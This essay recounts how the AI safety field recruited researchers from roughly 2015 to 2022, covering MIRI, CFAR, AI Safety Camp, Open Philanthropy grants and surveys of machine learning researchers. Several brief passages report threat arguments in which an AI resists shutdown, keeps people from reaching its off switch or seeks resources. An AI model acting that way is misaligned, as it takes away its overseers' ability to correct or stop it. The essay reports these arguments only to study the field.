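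Hiring also took longer than he had expected. He increasingly offered people an internship or a trial before a permanent job, so some of the promising candidates he met in 2019 could not have become employees that year. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 were similarly cautious.

MIRI rarely hired established machine learning researchers. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who joined in 2018 after attending a workshop, had been a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise. The four recruits announced in December 2019 were Evan Hubinger, who had designed a functional programming language and interned at OpenAI; a software engineer from Google and OpenAI; a student about to finish a mathematics degree; and a physics and philosophy graduate who had worked at a data science start-up. Some of them knew machine learning, but MIRI recruited from a different group of people than the laboratories'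 safety teams and Open Philanthropy did.

### Research that candidates could not read

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a better understanding of how to build alignable systems might also help people build dangerous ones, and he doubted that anyone could tell in advance which of MIRI's discoveries would do so. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for an answer instead of a single number, shows how large an error could be but does not make any computer faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot sort photographs by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine learning methods that can.

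Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. He and other researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything secret. Secrecy would also save the time they had spent explaining unfinished work to outsiders, since MIRI no longer considered outreach part of its job.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and called the overall drawbacks "substantial". When a laboratory publishes its work, strangers can try to extend it and send in the results, and both sides learn whether they would work well together. Ziegler, for example, had prepared for OpenAI partly by studying code it had published. MIRI's older mathematical papers were public, but programmers could learn little from them about what the new engineering work involved.

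Candidates could still learn Haskell. The recruiter suggested that it might even be worth working as a Haskell programmer in the hope of becoming good enough for MIRI, though he felt slightly awkward recommending a plan that prepared people for only one employer. MIRI also had an Open Philanthropy grant to support a few people while they retrained. But candidates and staff got to know each other mainly in person, so the workshops served much of the purpose that published papers serve elsewhere.

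### A workshop that was also a job interview

One applicant published a long account of the process after MIRI turned him down for an internship. He had worked on logic and the theory of computation at universities, and applied in 2019 after the recruiter encouraged software engineers in the EA movement to do so. He took an easy online programming quiz, had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, and spent 14 paid hours on a programming problem. MIRI then flew him to California for a workshop, having told him it wanted to meet him there before deciding.

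He found it hard to be a participant and a candidate at once. Circling required him to talk openly about his feelings in front of people who might be assessing him. Instructors also asked everyone to practise the reasoning techniques on a personal problem, and his most pressing problem was that he needed a job. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew whether MIRI would hire him. He told the recruiter during the week that the situation was awkward, and the recruiter agreed but said he could do nothing about it. MIRI rejected him about half a week after the workshop ended.

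The applicant also said during discussions that he was not convinced AI was as dangerous as the staff believed. A staff member replied that his questions showed he did not understand the risks. He suspected that this was why he didn't get the internship. MIRI kept its research private, and after the interviews, the test and the workshop, he still didn't know what its programmers did.

The recruiter replied publicly and in detail. He said the applicant was a very good programmer who knew less about AI safety than most candidates. He had guessed beforehand that MIRI would not be able to hire the applicant straight away, but thought the invitation was worth the risk. He confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter, which he thought was reasonable. He believed he had warned the applicant that parts of the week might be awkward. He said he was unusually open with candidates, though he wished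 he knew how to make the experience better. He also disputed the applicant's description of circling and several remarks the applicant had attributed to staff.

A CFAR organiser replied that the workshops were only partly meant to recruit for MIRI, and that she hoped participants would go into many kinds of safety work. She and her colleagues were slowly changing the format in response to complaints like the applicant's. He accepted that he had probably misremembered some conversations. He had enjoyed much of the week, admired the staff's concern for anyone distressed by the subject, and was pleased that MIRI had paid him for the test. Another commenter familiar with such events believed that most participants had a very good time and were less troubled by being assessed than he had been.

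This is one person's account, written after a rejection, but the recruiter's reply confirms its main point, that a candidate's behaviour at the workshop could decide whether MIRI hired him. This gave candidates a reason to hide their doubts about AI risk at an event meant to help people think honestly about it. An attendee of CFAR's 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers wrote that it had left him similarly confused, and that MIRI had been wrong to reject the candidate, whom he considered a careful thinker.

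### The end of the hiring push

In December 2019 MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the new research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or they had gone about it badly, but he thought they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built AGI. Some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving, some were trying to rescue it and others were moving on to different experiments. MIRI's spending had grown from a budget of $1.75 million in 2016 to about $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the cost of relocating staff during the COVID-19 pandemic.

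MIRI and CFAR held their last workshop for computer scientists in early 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic made them stop. CFAR said in 2021 that the workshops had not resumed mainly because the research for which MIRI had been hiring had ended. MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them, but it no longer needed recruits as much. CFAR was willing to hold similar events with other partners. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans for more.

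CFAR presented itself as an organisation that taught people to reason better, but in an online argument in October 2021 a critic faulted it for serving as a source of recruits for MIRI. CFAR replied that this was no longer true. A former staff member added that recruiting had been a small part of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018, although it ran some programmes for recruiting and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. The critic answered that CFAR's denial was misleading because it applied only to 2021, while the complaint was about earlier years.

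CFAR's own figures largely support the critic for 2018 and 2019, when about half of its workshop output went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research. But CFAR published that figure in 2019, and the name of its AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop made the subject clear. The criticism applies better to its ordinary workshops, where people who came to improve their reasoning may not have realised that staff were also looking for future MIRI researchers.

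### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, first held in Gran Canaria in April 2018, took a cheaper approach. Tom McGrath and his fellow organisers were volunteers, two of whom had joined after finding the project's Facebook group. They had no jobs to offer and wanted people who were already convinced that alignment mattered but needed practice and collaborators. Participants proposed the topics, formed teams around the most popular ones, and prepared online for about six weeks before spending ten days together.

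The camp had some ties to MIRI and CFAR. MIRI gave €3,223 towards the first camp, more than a quarter of its cost, and two mentors with experience of CFAR workshops looked after the participants. The figures below come from the camp's own records, which AISC published.

| Camp | Applicants | Participants | Teams | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Canaria, April 2018 | 31 | 20 | 5 | €579 |
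| Near Prague, October 2018 | 57 | 27 | 10 | €547 |
| Madrid, April–May 2019 | 69 | 28 | 9 | €750 |
| Online, May 2020 | 36 | 24 | 6 | $465 |

A place at the camp cost little, partly because the organisers were unpaid and some bought items with their own money. Most of the first organisers were exhausted by the end and did not want to lead another camp soon, so several participants took over. Experts' time was as scarce as McGrath had feared. Many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice, and the organisers could not tell which specialists they needed until the teams had chosen their topics.

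Within a month of the first camp, Christiano had given one team money to continue its work on bounded rationality (the study of reasoning with limited time and computing power), and another team was writing a paper. At least two of the 20 participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and another eight felt more motivated or confident about research. The organisers noted that many of the rest were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

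The best estimate of the camp's longer-term effect comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned. Arb traced 101 people who attended the three online camps between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-one of them first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whom the camp might plausibly have brought into AI safety. Allowing for uncertainty, it put the true rate at 5% to 10%. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

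Arb Research estimated that each new researcher cost about $12,000 to $30,000, based on the organisers' proposed budgets for later camps with about 100 participants a year. The estimate had no comparison group, and many participants were already interested in safety, so some of the eight would probably have entered the field anyway. The rate looks better than the roughly 4% for the workshops for computer scientists, but the two are hard to compare because Arb counted people who had published research up to three years after a camp, whereas CFAR counted jobs and internships, some only months after a workshop.

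## Whom to recruit, and what drew people in

AI Safety Camp gave research practice to people who were already convinced that alignment mattered. Open Philanthropy's grants to professors instead paid accomplished researchers to take up a subject that many of them had never studied. Recruiters had to divide limited time between persuading machine learning experts that safety mattered and teaching machine learning to people who already thought so. People in the field still disagreed in 2026 about which approach had served it better.

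### Persuading experts

Dewey argued for persuasion by comparing two futures. In one, transformative AI arrives when few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, such people, including some of the best machine learning researchers, have worked together for years and criticised each other's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second.

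By 2017 he was also more confident that persuasion could work. He had found it "easier than expected" to identify research that academics could do well and that Open Philanthropy considered important. When Open Philanthropy held a workshop for professors it funded or might fund, they quickly took up alignment problems close to their existing work. Some may have been hoping for a grant, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

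There were also far more experts than worried people. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an EA Forum essay, counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. As far as its author knew, only 37 of them worked on safety full-time. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers reached 3,030 people through the author lists of just two conferences. If one in a hundred had moved to alignment, the number of full-time researchers on the forum would have nearly doubled. The essay also argued that experts could help without changing subject, because at least some work on current systems would probably be useful for aligning AGI. It acknowledged the objection that most of these researchers were not trying to solve that problem.

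The 2019 survey suggests that many experts would have listened. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

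The respondents were mostly concerned about the near future. When asked what companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years, they gave their highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, privacy, and mass surveillance. They considered value alignment less important than the American public did, even though Zhang and colleagues defined it broadly enough to include AI being "safe" and "trustworthy". A recruiter could therefore expect more interest in reliability than in alignment.

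### Training people who were already worried

80,000 Hours and MIRI both encouraged programmers who were worried about AI risk to learn machine learning. These recruits did not need persuading that the risk mattered, and they had a reason to judge a project by whether it reduced that risk as well as by whether a conference would accept it. Ziegler, one such programmer, had become employable after six weeks of self-study.

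Another argument for first recruiting people who were already worried is that persuading experts can distort the ideas. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that machine learning and alignment researchers had used different basic concepts. Machine learning researchers in the 2010s thought of a system's goal as the reward function its designers had given it, so telling an AI what to do in ordinary language made little sense to them. They had similar trouble with situational awareness, a system's understanding of what it is and its circumstances.

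Ngo thinks that translating between the two sets of concepts took a lot of work and achieved little. Experts raised objections that seemed petty to alignment researchers. Those who accepted an idea in principle often didn't follow it through, partly because doing so would have disrupted their career plans. Alignment researchers also confused themselves by adapting their ideas to suit the experts. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralisation", a term for a system learning the wrong goal from its training. He thinks the term wrongly implies that the training data pointed to one correct goal, when the same data can fit many.

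Ngo concluded that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, had made a "significant mistake" by pushing so hard for engagement with machine learning. He accepted that mainstream researchers had made alignment researchers more precise and better informed about existing work. He has a good case that some of the unfamiliar concepts were sound, since people now routinely give language models instructions and test them for situational awareness. But learning from human preferences also began as an alignment idea, and Christiano and Amodei brought it into wide use by turning it into ordinary machine learning. Ngo was unsure about one of his own examples, Owain Evans's work on how language models combine facts from separate parts of their training data. Describing that work in machine learning terms seemed to have helped the research.

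### Time, cost and supervision

Machine learning experts could start safety research sooner than newcomers who were worried about AI. Levine and Dragan already studied how robots learn, so they could work on badly specified objectives as soon as they had funding. A worried programmer first needed weeks or months of study and would then usually begin by implementing other people's ideas, while someone who was worried but could not program needed years.

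Training programmers who were worried about AI risk cost less per person than funding machine learning researchers. MIRI's AI Safety Retraining Program paid a few programmers to study for several months, whereas Open Philanthropy supported Levine, Dragan and their students for four years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also combined the two approaches by giving scholarships to two AI researchers who already shared its goals.

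| Programme | Aimed at | People funded | Length | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to Levine and Dragan | Experts | 4 students, plus a fifth of 2 professors' time | 4 years | $363,000 per student |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 | Mainstream PhD students | 7 | Up to 5 years | $178,000 |
| Scholarships, 2018 | Students who shared the funder's goals | 2 | 2 years | $80,000 |
| AI Safety Retraining Program | Worried programmers | 3 by November 2019 | 3–6 months | At most $50,000 |

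The last figure is an upper bound because it assumes that the three recipients used the whole grant. All four figures measure the cost of people's time, not the cost of gaining a new safety researcher. A grant bought very little if the professor would have done similar work anyway. But a grant or conversation that permanently changed a professor's interests was a bargain, because the university would go on paying the salary for decades.

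A persuaded professor could also supervise students. Levine and Dragan could take on four between them under one grant, while each worried newcomer needed months or years of supervision before being able to supervise anyone else. But a professor new to safety might not know which problems mattered. Open Philanthropy tried to make up for this through regular conversations with Liang and others.

Finding a safety expert did not entirely solve the problem either, because the experts disagreed. In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also recruited for the institute, wrote in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that the field was "growing in an awkward way", with many people joining who had very different pictures of the problem. He asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts would think their research direction misguided.

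### Losing recruits to other work

People worried about AI could drift away from safety work without noticing. Andrew Critch of Russell's centre warned of this in an email that a correspondent published as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). Advisers were telling people who cared about safety to go into capabilities research so that they would be in a position to help later. Critch expected these people to feel pressure to pretend, even to themselves, that their ordinary work was "relevant to safety". Companies and university departments would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would feel safer although nobody was doing the necessary research. This worried him more than the possibility that they would speed up AI or fail to change their employers.

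Critch had seen this among environmentalists. Some studied the roots of one arbitrary species of tree and told themselves they were working on climate change. When he asked how the research would help, they could say only that it seemed relevant somehow. He contrasted them with climate scientists who had estimated their own chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He did not object to research on tree roots, as long as nobody called it climate change prevention.

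He advised worried individuals to enter a good graduate school, spend the first years learning whatever would help them understand safety without claiming to contribute to it yet, and turn to safety research once they were ready. This avoids pretence, but it works only if the student still wants to switch to safety several years later.

People could also disagree in good faith about whether some research counted as safety or capabilities. One reader replied to Critch that teaching machines to learn from fewer examples looks like capabilities research, but that a machine might need this ability to learn human values accurately. A recruit could sincerely make a similar argument for much of ordinary machine learning.

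Experts who took up safety for a grant could more easily stop working on it, since they had never left their original subject. There is little evidence about how often people in either group did stop, and most of the few early departures after MIRI's workshops were from internships, which were temporary.

### The field's reputation

The field recruited mostly people who already agreed with it, which made it look like a closed group. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion of the field to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger told the same publication that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe".

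The closed group had practical advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Members could also exchange results faster than conferences could review them. But they got less outside criticism. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

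Transformer concluded that the insularity could become a liability because the field needed the trust of people outside it. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which it names as the most prominent funder in the same tight network. Persuading mainstream researchers was the better strategy for the field's reputation, since an established professor could vouch for the subject to colleagues who would ignore a newcomer from the EA movement. Ngo might accept that and still think the strategy muddled the field's ideas too much to be worthwhile.

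### The AI Safety Retraining Program

MIRI's small retraining programme tested fairly directly whether worried programmers could move into safety research. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* dates the $150,000 grant for it to June 2018. MIRI was to give stipends and guidance to programmers and other technically skilled people who were considering a career change. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI thought the money would make it easier for "aligned individuals" to leave their jobs and work full-time on safety. It expected each person to need three to six months.

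Shlegeris ran the programme and chose the recipients. MIRI took no formal applications, so anyone interested had to email him. The programme had made two grants by September 2018 and only one more by November 2019, when Shlegeris described it as paying for three months of machine learning study. He had met all three recipients while recruiting for MIRI.

Someone asked him publicly whether the stipends were only for people already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety. He answered that a sceptic could be a good fit, but only one who wanted to spend a few months seriously engaging with the arguments. He said he was not looking for people who were excited about machine learning and might take up a safety topic if they happened to find an interesting one.

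Two of the three recipients had finished by then, and both had reproduced several deep reinforcement learning papers, much as Ziegler had. One got a job in AI safety. The other became a data scientist and still hoped to move into safety. The third was still studying.

One success out of two is almost no evidence of the programme's true success rate, which could statistically be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Both people learned the technical skills but only one found a safety job, which is more informative. A few months of study could teach a strong programmer to reproduce published work, but getting a safety job also depended on there being a vacancy.

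The programme funded few people, even though MIRI met perhaps 240 people at its workshops in roughly the same period and Shlegeris spent about half his time on recruiting and outreach. Probably few people were good enough for him to fund, not yet ready for a safety job, and willing to give up their current job for a chance at one. The programme also found its candidates through one recruiter, so it would have missed many who qualified.

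### What 217 recruits remembered

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked a much larger group how they had come to do their work. Claire Zabel, who had investigated the retraining grant, led the project with her colleague Eli Rose. They were interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future. Many respondents worked on AI safety, while others worked on biosecurity or on enlarging the EA movement.

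The sample was deliberately narrow. Staff and advisers suggested people whose careers they considered especially valuable and whose promise they had mostly noticed since mid-2017. Candidates had to know EA ideas or people well enough not to find the questions strange. Of 242 people invited, 217 replied, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 or a charitable donation of the same amount.

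Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important items. They rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places only after that. The staff counted a small benefit as one point, a moderate one as three and a large one as ten, and subtracted points for harm. They also gave more weight to respondents whose careers they thought would do more good.

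Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, gave organisations roughly 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups or discussion sites 10%. These figures cover only answers to the open question that named a particular person or one of the 34 listed items. Those answers made up about 38% of the total. Many of the others mentioned things such as an altruistic temperament, a supportive family or the EA community in general. The right-hand column below shows each category's approximate share of all 867 answers.

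| Category | Share of the classified answers | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% | 15% |
| Specific people | 30% | 12% |
| Books, articles and blogs | 15% | 6% |
| Groups and discussion sites | 10% | 4% |

80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI, local and university EA groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were among the influences that did well on every measure the staff used. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did as well or better on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI had helped people mainly by employing them. It scored much higher once the staff weighted the answers, because the staff rated its employees' careers highly and those employees credited it. CFAR's score came from its own workshops and the ones it ran with MIRI. Organisations and writings associated with the rationality community tended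 to attract more negative reactions than the others.

The results depended heavily on how the staff asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it appeared on the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents named influences unprompted. Some respondents may have wanted to please a funder, and others may have been crediting it for organisations it funded. The staff recommended largely ignoring Open Philanthropy's high ranking. Leaders of several listed organisations, including 80,000 Hours and CFAR, had commented on the questionnaire's design.

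Rose described the survey as mostly "data about success stories", since people who had read 80,000 Hours and lost interest, or encountered the EA movement and disliked it, were very unlikely to be in it. Shlegeris had worried about people who tried and failed. He thought the movement should give talented graduates simple career advice. He called the distress of those who could not follow it "collateral damage" and did not know what to do about it.

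The survey also cannot show what would have drawn mainstream researchers into AI safety. A PhD student who took up robustness because of the Open Phil fellowship but never became interested in EA would have been a success for the fellowship, yet Open Philanthropy would probably not have sent them the questionnaire. Most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey is a good record of how EA drew people in during those years, but much less informative about recruitment by other routes.

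### Which incentives mattered

The two groups probably responded to different incentives. For people already worried about AI, the most likely order of importance was conviction, supervision, the company of peers, money and publishable problems. For mainstream researchers, the company of peers and good problems probably came first, then money, with conviction about catastrophic risk last. Supervision mattered to them mainly while they were students.

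The best evidence on mainstream researchers comes from people who were choosing jobs in this period. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had written AI dissertations at leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. The survey had no questions about AI safety, and only 11% of those approached completed it, but the respondents were representative in gender, nationality and country of employment.

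**Conviction.** Most of the laboratories' early safety staff had cared about the subject before anyone hired them, and MIRI required the same of most candidates for retraining. About half of the PhDs called positive social impact extremely important in an attractive job, but it had counted for less when they chose one. Mainstream researchers could still act on a strong moral objection. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition in 2018 against its work on a military project. A possible catastrophe decades away had much less effect than something an employer was doing or might soon do.

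**Supervision.** Supervision mattered less for attracting people than for determining how many could enter the field. MIRI's stipends gave people time to study, while MATS later gave its trainees mentors as well. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of a group of 36 were working full-time on safety within about five months. This is higher than MIRI's one in two, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of mentors, because MATS had selected its trainees carefully, there were many more safety jobs by 2024, and a third of the group were doing independent research, which does not require an employer. Stronger evidence that supervision limited entry is that organisations with money to spend repeatedly turned people away because nobody had time to supervise them.

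Colleagues are the incentive with the best evidence for both groups. Between 64% and 70% of the PhDs said that colleagues and professional culture were extremely important in a job. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey gave specific people nearly a third of the classified credit, and a few individuals appeared to have done as much through advice and introductions as entire organisations. Krueger's long arguments with Bengio may have been another example. But a mainstream researcher who moved to a safety team might have had to leave a larger and more respected group of colleagues, whereas a worried programmer was often joining friends.

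**Publishable problems.** The PhDs rated interesting technical challenges and the freedom to pursue their own research about as highly as they rated colleagues. Aiken et al. did not ask whether the work had to be publishable, but academic careers depended on papers, and safety topics with clear experiments drew the most researchers. At the ICLR safety workshop in 2019, for example, far more papers dealt with adversarial examples than with long-term safety. Well-defined problems were therefore a good way to attract mainstream researchers, but these researchers chose topics where progress was easiest to measure, which were not necessarily the ones most relevant to long-term danger. Recruits who were worried about AI risk depended less on publication, and some joined MIRI after it had stopped publishing most of its results.

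The PhDs rated salary below colleagues and good problems, though about half still called it extremely important. It mattered more to international graduates working in the United States, 61% of whom counted it among their main reasons for choosing a job, compared with 41% of American citizens. Respondents could name up to five reasons, and 44% of the same international graduates named immigration, a problem that a study stipend would not usually have solved.

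Nonprofits struggled to compete on pay, but they also rarely approached researchers about jobs. Only 34% of the PhDs would consider working for a nonprofit, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for a university. They thought nonprofits offered the best chance of doing good but disliked the salaries. Companies or universities had approached most of them about a job, while nonprofits had approached fewer than one in five. Safety organisations might have recruited a few more experts by contacting them.

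A modest income was often enough for people worried about AI, but few could do without one, as the MATS alumni's answers about stipends suggest. Matching company pay became much harder. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that PhDs in corporate research could earn up to five times a professor's average salary of $155,000, or about $775,000 a year, enough to cover the $40,000 stipends of 19 Open Phil fellows.

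## How much to say about catastrophe

Recruiters also had to decide how openly to talk about the danger that worried them. If they talked about robustness and accidents, a machine learning researcher could take up the subject without believing anything unusual, but might never think about catastrophic risk. Starting with human extinction would make the purpose of the work clear, but the researcher might dismiss the recruiter as unscientific.

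Most of the larger efforts chose the milder message. The 2015 open letter did not use the word "risk", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its problems with a cleaning robot, and the Open Phil AI Fellowship accepted any topic within AI. The main exception was MIRI, which told potential recruits in 2018 that it saw AGI as "a likely cause of existential catastrophes", meaning ones that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

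### Methods that serve both purposes

Recruiters lose little by using the milder message if the same research prevents both small accidents and large ones. Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction more openly than almost anyone else in machine learning, but they argued in 2020 that most work that might help humanity survive AI is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. They added that researchers tend to explain this work in terms of the smaller problems because those are concrete. They called this "a feature, not a bug", since it could lead people with different worries to work together.

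A self-driving car, for example, can kill its passengers but cannot endanger humanity. A method for making the car safe would still help protect humanity if it also worked on far more capable systems. Critch and Krueger extended the argument to fairness, accountability and transparency. Few people count these as safety problems today, but if AI gains enough influence over the world, mistakes in how people govern AI could threaten human survival.

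Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Russell's centre in Berkeley, was optimistic for another reason. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he very roughly estimated a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further work by those already concerned about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail disastrously. He also expected researchers to fix the underlying causes of failures instead of patching the symptoms. As evidence, he said that "a ton of research into fairness" followed once someone noticed AI systems were treating people unfairly. If Shah is right, the main need is for many capable researchers who respond to failures, and their original reasons for joining the field matter less.

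Critch and Krueger worried that people would stop listening if too many dramatic warnings later looked unreasonable. They also thought that the subject's association with science fiction had deterred some academics, and that press reports drawing on science fiction had made this worse.

The argument for shared methods depends on the methods still working as systems improve, and Critch and Krueger did not assume they would. A technique that works only on weak systems can create a false sense of security. Switching off a faulty machine works, for example, until the machine runs a country's food distribution and nobody dares to stop it, or until it can keep people from reaching the switch.

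### MIRI's case against outreach

In November 2018 MIRI told supporters that by alignment research "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". MIRI was not trying to make machine learning researchers take AGI safety more seriously, to build the field or to gain influence. It had the impression that such efforts already made up "a large majority" of the research activity motivated by concern about AGI. It added in a footnote that some people worked only on outreach, while many others chose technical problems "with a stated goal of strengthening the field and drawing others into it".

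MIRI accepted that well-aimed outreach could be highly valuable, but complained that too few people were working directly on the central problems. It named Christiano, at OpenAI, as someone outside MIRI who was doing so.

MIRI also thought that some confusions can be cleared up only after others, so extra people may not speed up the work much. It believed such advances often came from small groups, and that other scientists adopted the ideas quickly once they were clear. Its example was Michael Faraday, who recorded many electromagnetic phenomena in long laboratory notes but could not express them mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced hundreds of pages of those notes to three lines. On this view, Faraday did not need to persuade other physicists to read his notebooks, because they could wait for Maxwell's equations. MIRI believed that machine learning researchers had likewise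 begun to take AI risk seriously only after its advocates cleared up their own confusion, and that campaigning in 1998 would have achieved little.

MIRI had concluded that making existing networks more reliable would not be enough. If it was right, choosing problems for their appeal could leave hardly anyone working on the danger that had prompted the recruiting, even if the field grew every year. A researcher who picks a robustness problem because reviewers will like it attracts students who enjoy robustness problems, and those students later recruit others in the same way.

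MIRI gave no figures to support its claim about the "large majority". It was also doing some outreach through the workshops it ran with CFAR, and the statement was partly a job advertisement for engineers. Its account of how concern about AI spread leaves out the rapid progress of deep learning, which probably did at least as much as clearer arguments to make advanced AI seem worth worrying about. By the end of 2020, the research that MIRI had put ahead of outreach had largely failed. This weakens the case for leaving the problem to a small group, though it does not show that outreach would have done more good.

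Shah and MIRI's most useful disagreement was about what would happen before a catastrophe. Shah said he had more faith than MIRI that researchers would fix problems as they came up, and that he thought gradual progress much more likely than a sudden jump. A large field of reliability researchers can change direction in time if there is plenty of warning, but with little warning the world will depend on whoever was already working on the right problem.

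### What machine learning researchers thought

Recruiters chose their message partly by guessing what would put researchers off. Four studies surveyed or interviewed researchers directly. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew its respondents from the 1,634 people who had published at NIPS and ICML in 2015. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to those conferences in 2021. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated several of the 2016 questions.

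| Study | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Does Stuart Russell's argument about advanced AI point at an important problem? | About two-thirds: at least moderately important |
| 2016 survey | How valuable is it to work on this problem today? | About a third: at least as valuable as other AI problems |
| 2016 survey | How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 47–49%: more than now |
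| 2019 survey (524 respondents) | How much should AI safety research be prioritised relative to today? | 68%: more |
| 2022 interviews (97 people) | Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is this dangerous? | 55 of the 95 who responded agreed at some point |
| 2022 survey | How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 69%: more than now |

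The 2016 survey quoted Russell's argument that if people give a capable system a goal that leaves out something they care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme while pursuing the goal. He also argued that the system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. Most respondents thought this was a real problem, but most also thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. A recruiter therefore had less trouble convincing researchers that the danger was possible than that it deserved their time now.

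These answers are evidence against the idea that any mention of catastrophe would drive researchers away. But researchers risked nothing by answering a survey in private, whereas Krueger had found that raising the subject among colleagues could be embarrassing. AI Impacts also asked whether public worries about AI came from misunderstandings, and 74 people described the most important ones. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away AGI was, 11 objected to the idea of AI controlling or fighting humanity, and seven blamed fiction. A recruiter who began by describing a robot uprising would have confirmed what these researchers disliked about the subject.

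Support for safety research appears to have jumped between 2016 and 2019, but Zhang and colleagues warned that the two surveys had defined it differently. The 2016 survey defined it as research meant mainly to minimise the risks of AI, and its examples included work on long-term existential risks. The 2019 survey defined it as research on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, and did not mention existential risk. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the change in wording, a choice that recruiters also faced when they described the field. The rise was probably real by 2022, when AI Impacts found 69% support and compared it directly with the 49% in its own earlier survey.

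Researchers did not become more worried about extinction over the same period. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question and got a median of 2%. Answers varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, while a quarter put it at zero. Many researchers had evidently come to support safety research without becoming more afraid of catastrophe, as one would expect if the milder message had spread.

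### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates's interviews are the best evidence of how researchers responded when someone explained the danger directly. About three-quarters of them had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty who had not heard of alignment still accepted the argument for it. Gates also asked whether highly intelligent systems would have reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and 55 of 91 agreed at some point that the systems would and that this was dangerous.

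Those who disagreed often expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or thought that testing would catch dangerous systems before anyone used them. Others replied that people don't share one another's goals either, and that humanity has survived this so far.

People who agreed with the arguments seldom changed their work as a result. Of the 55 people who gave some answer about whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. This overstates the general level of interest, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Some of the uninterested said they would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems, of the kind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had tried to provide.

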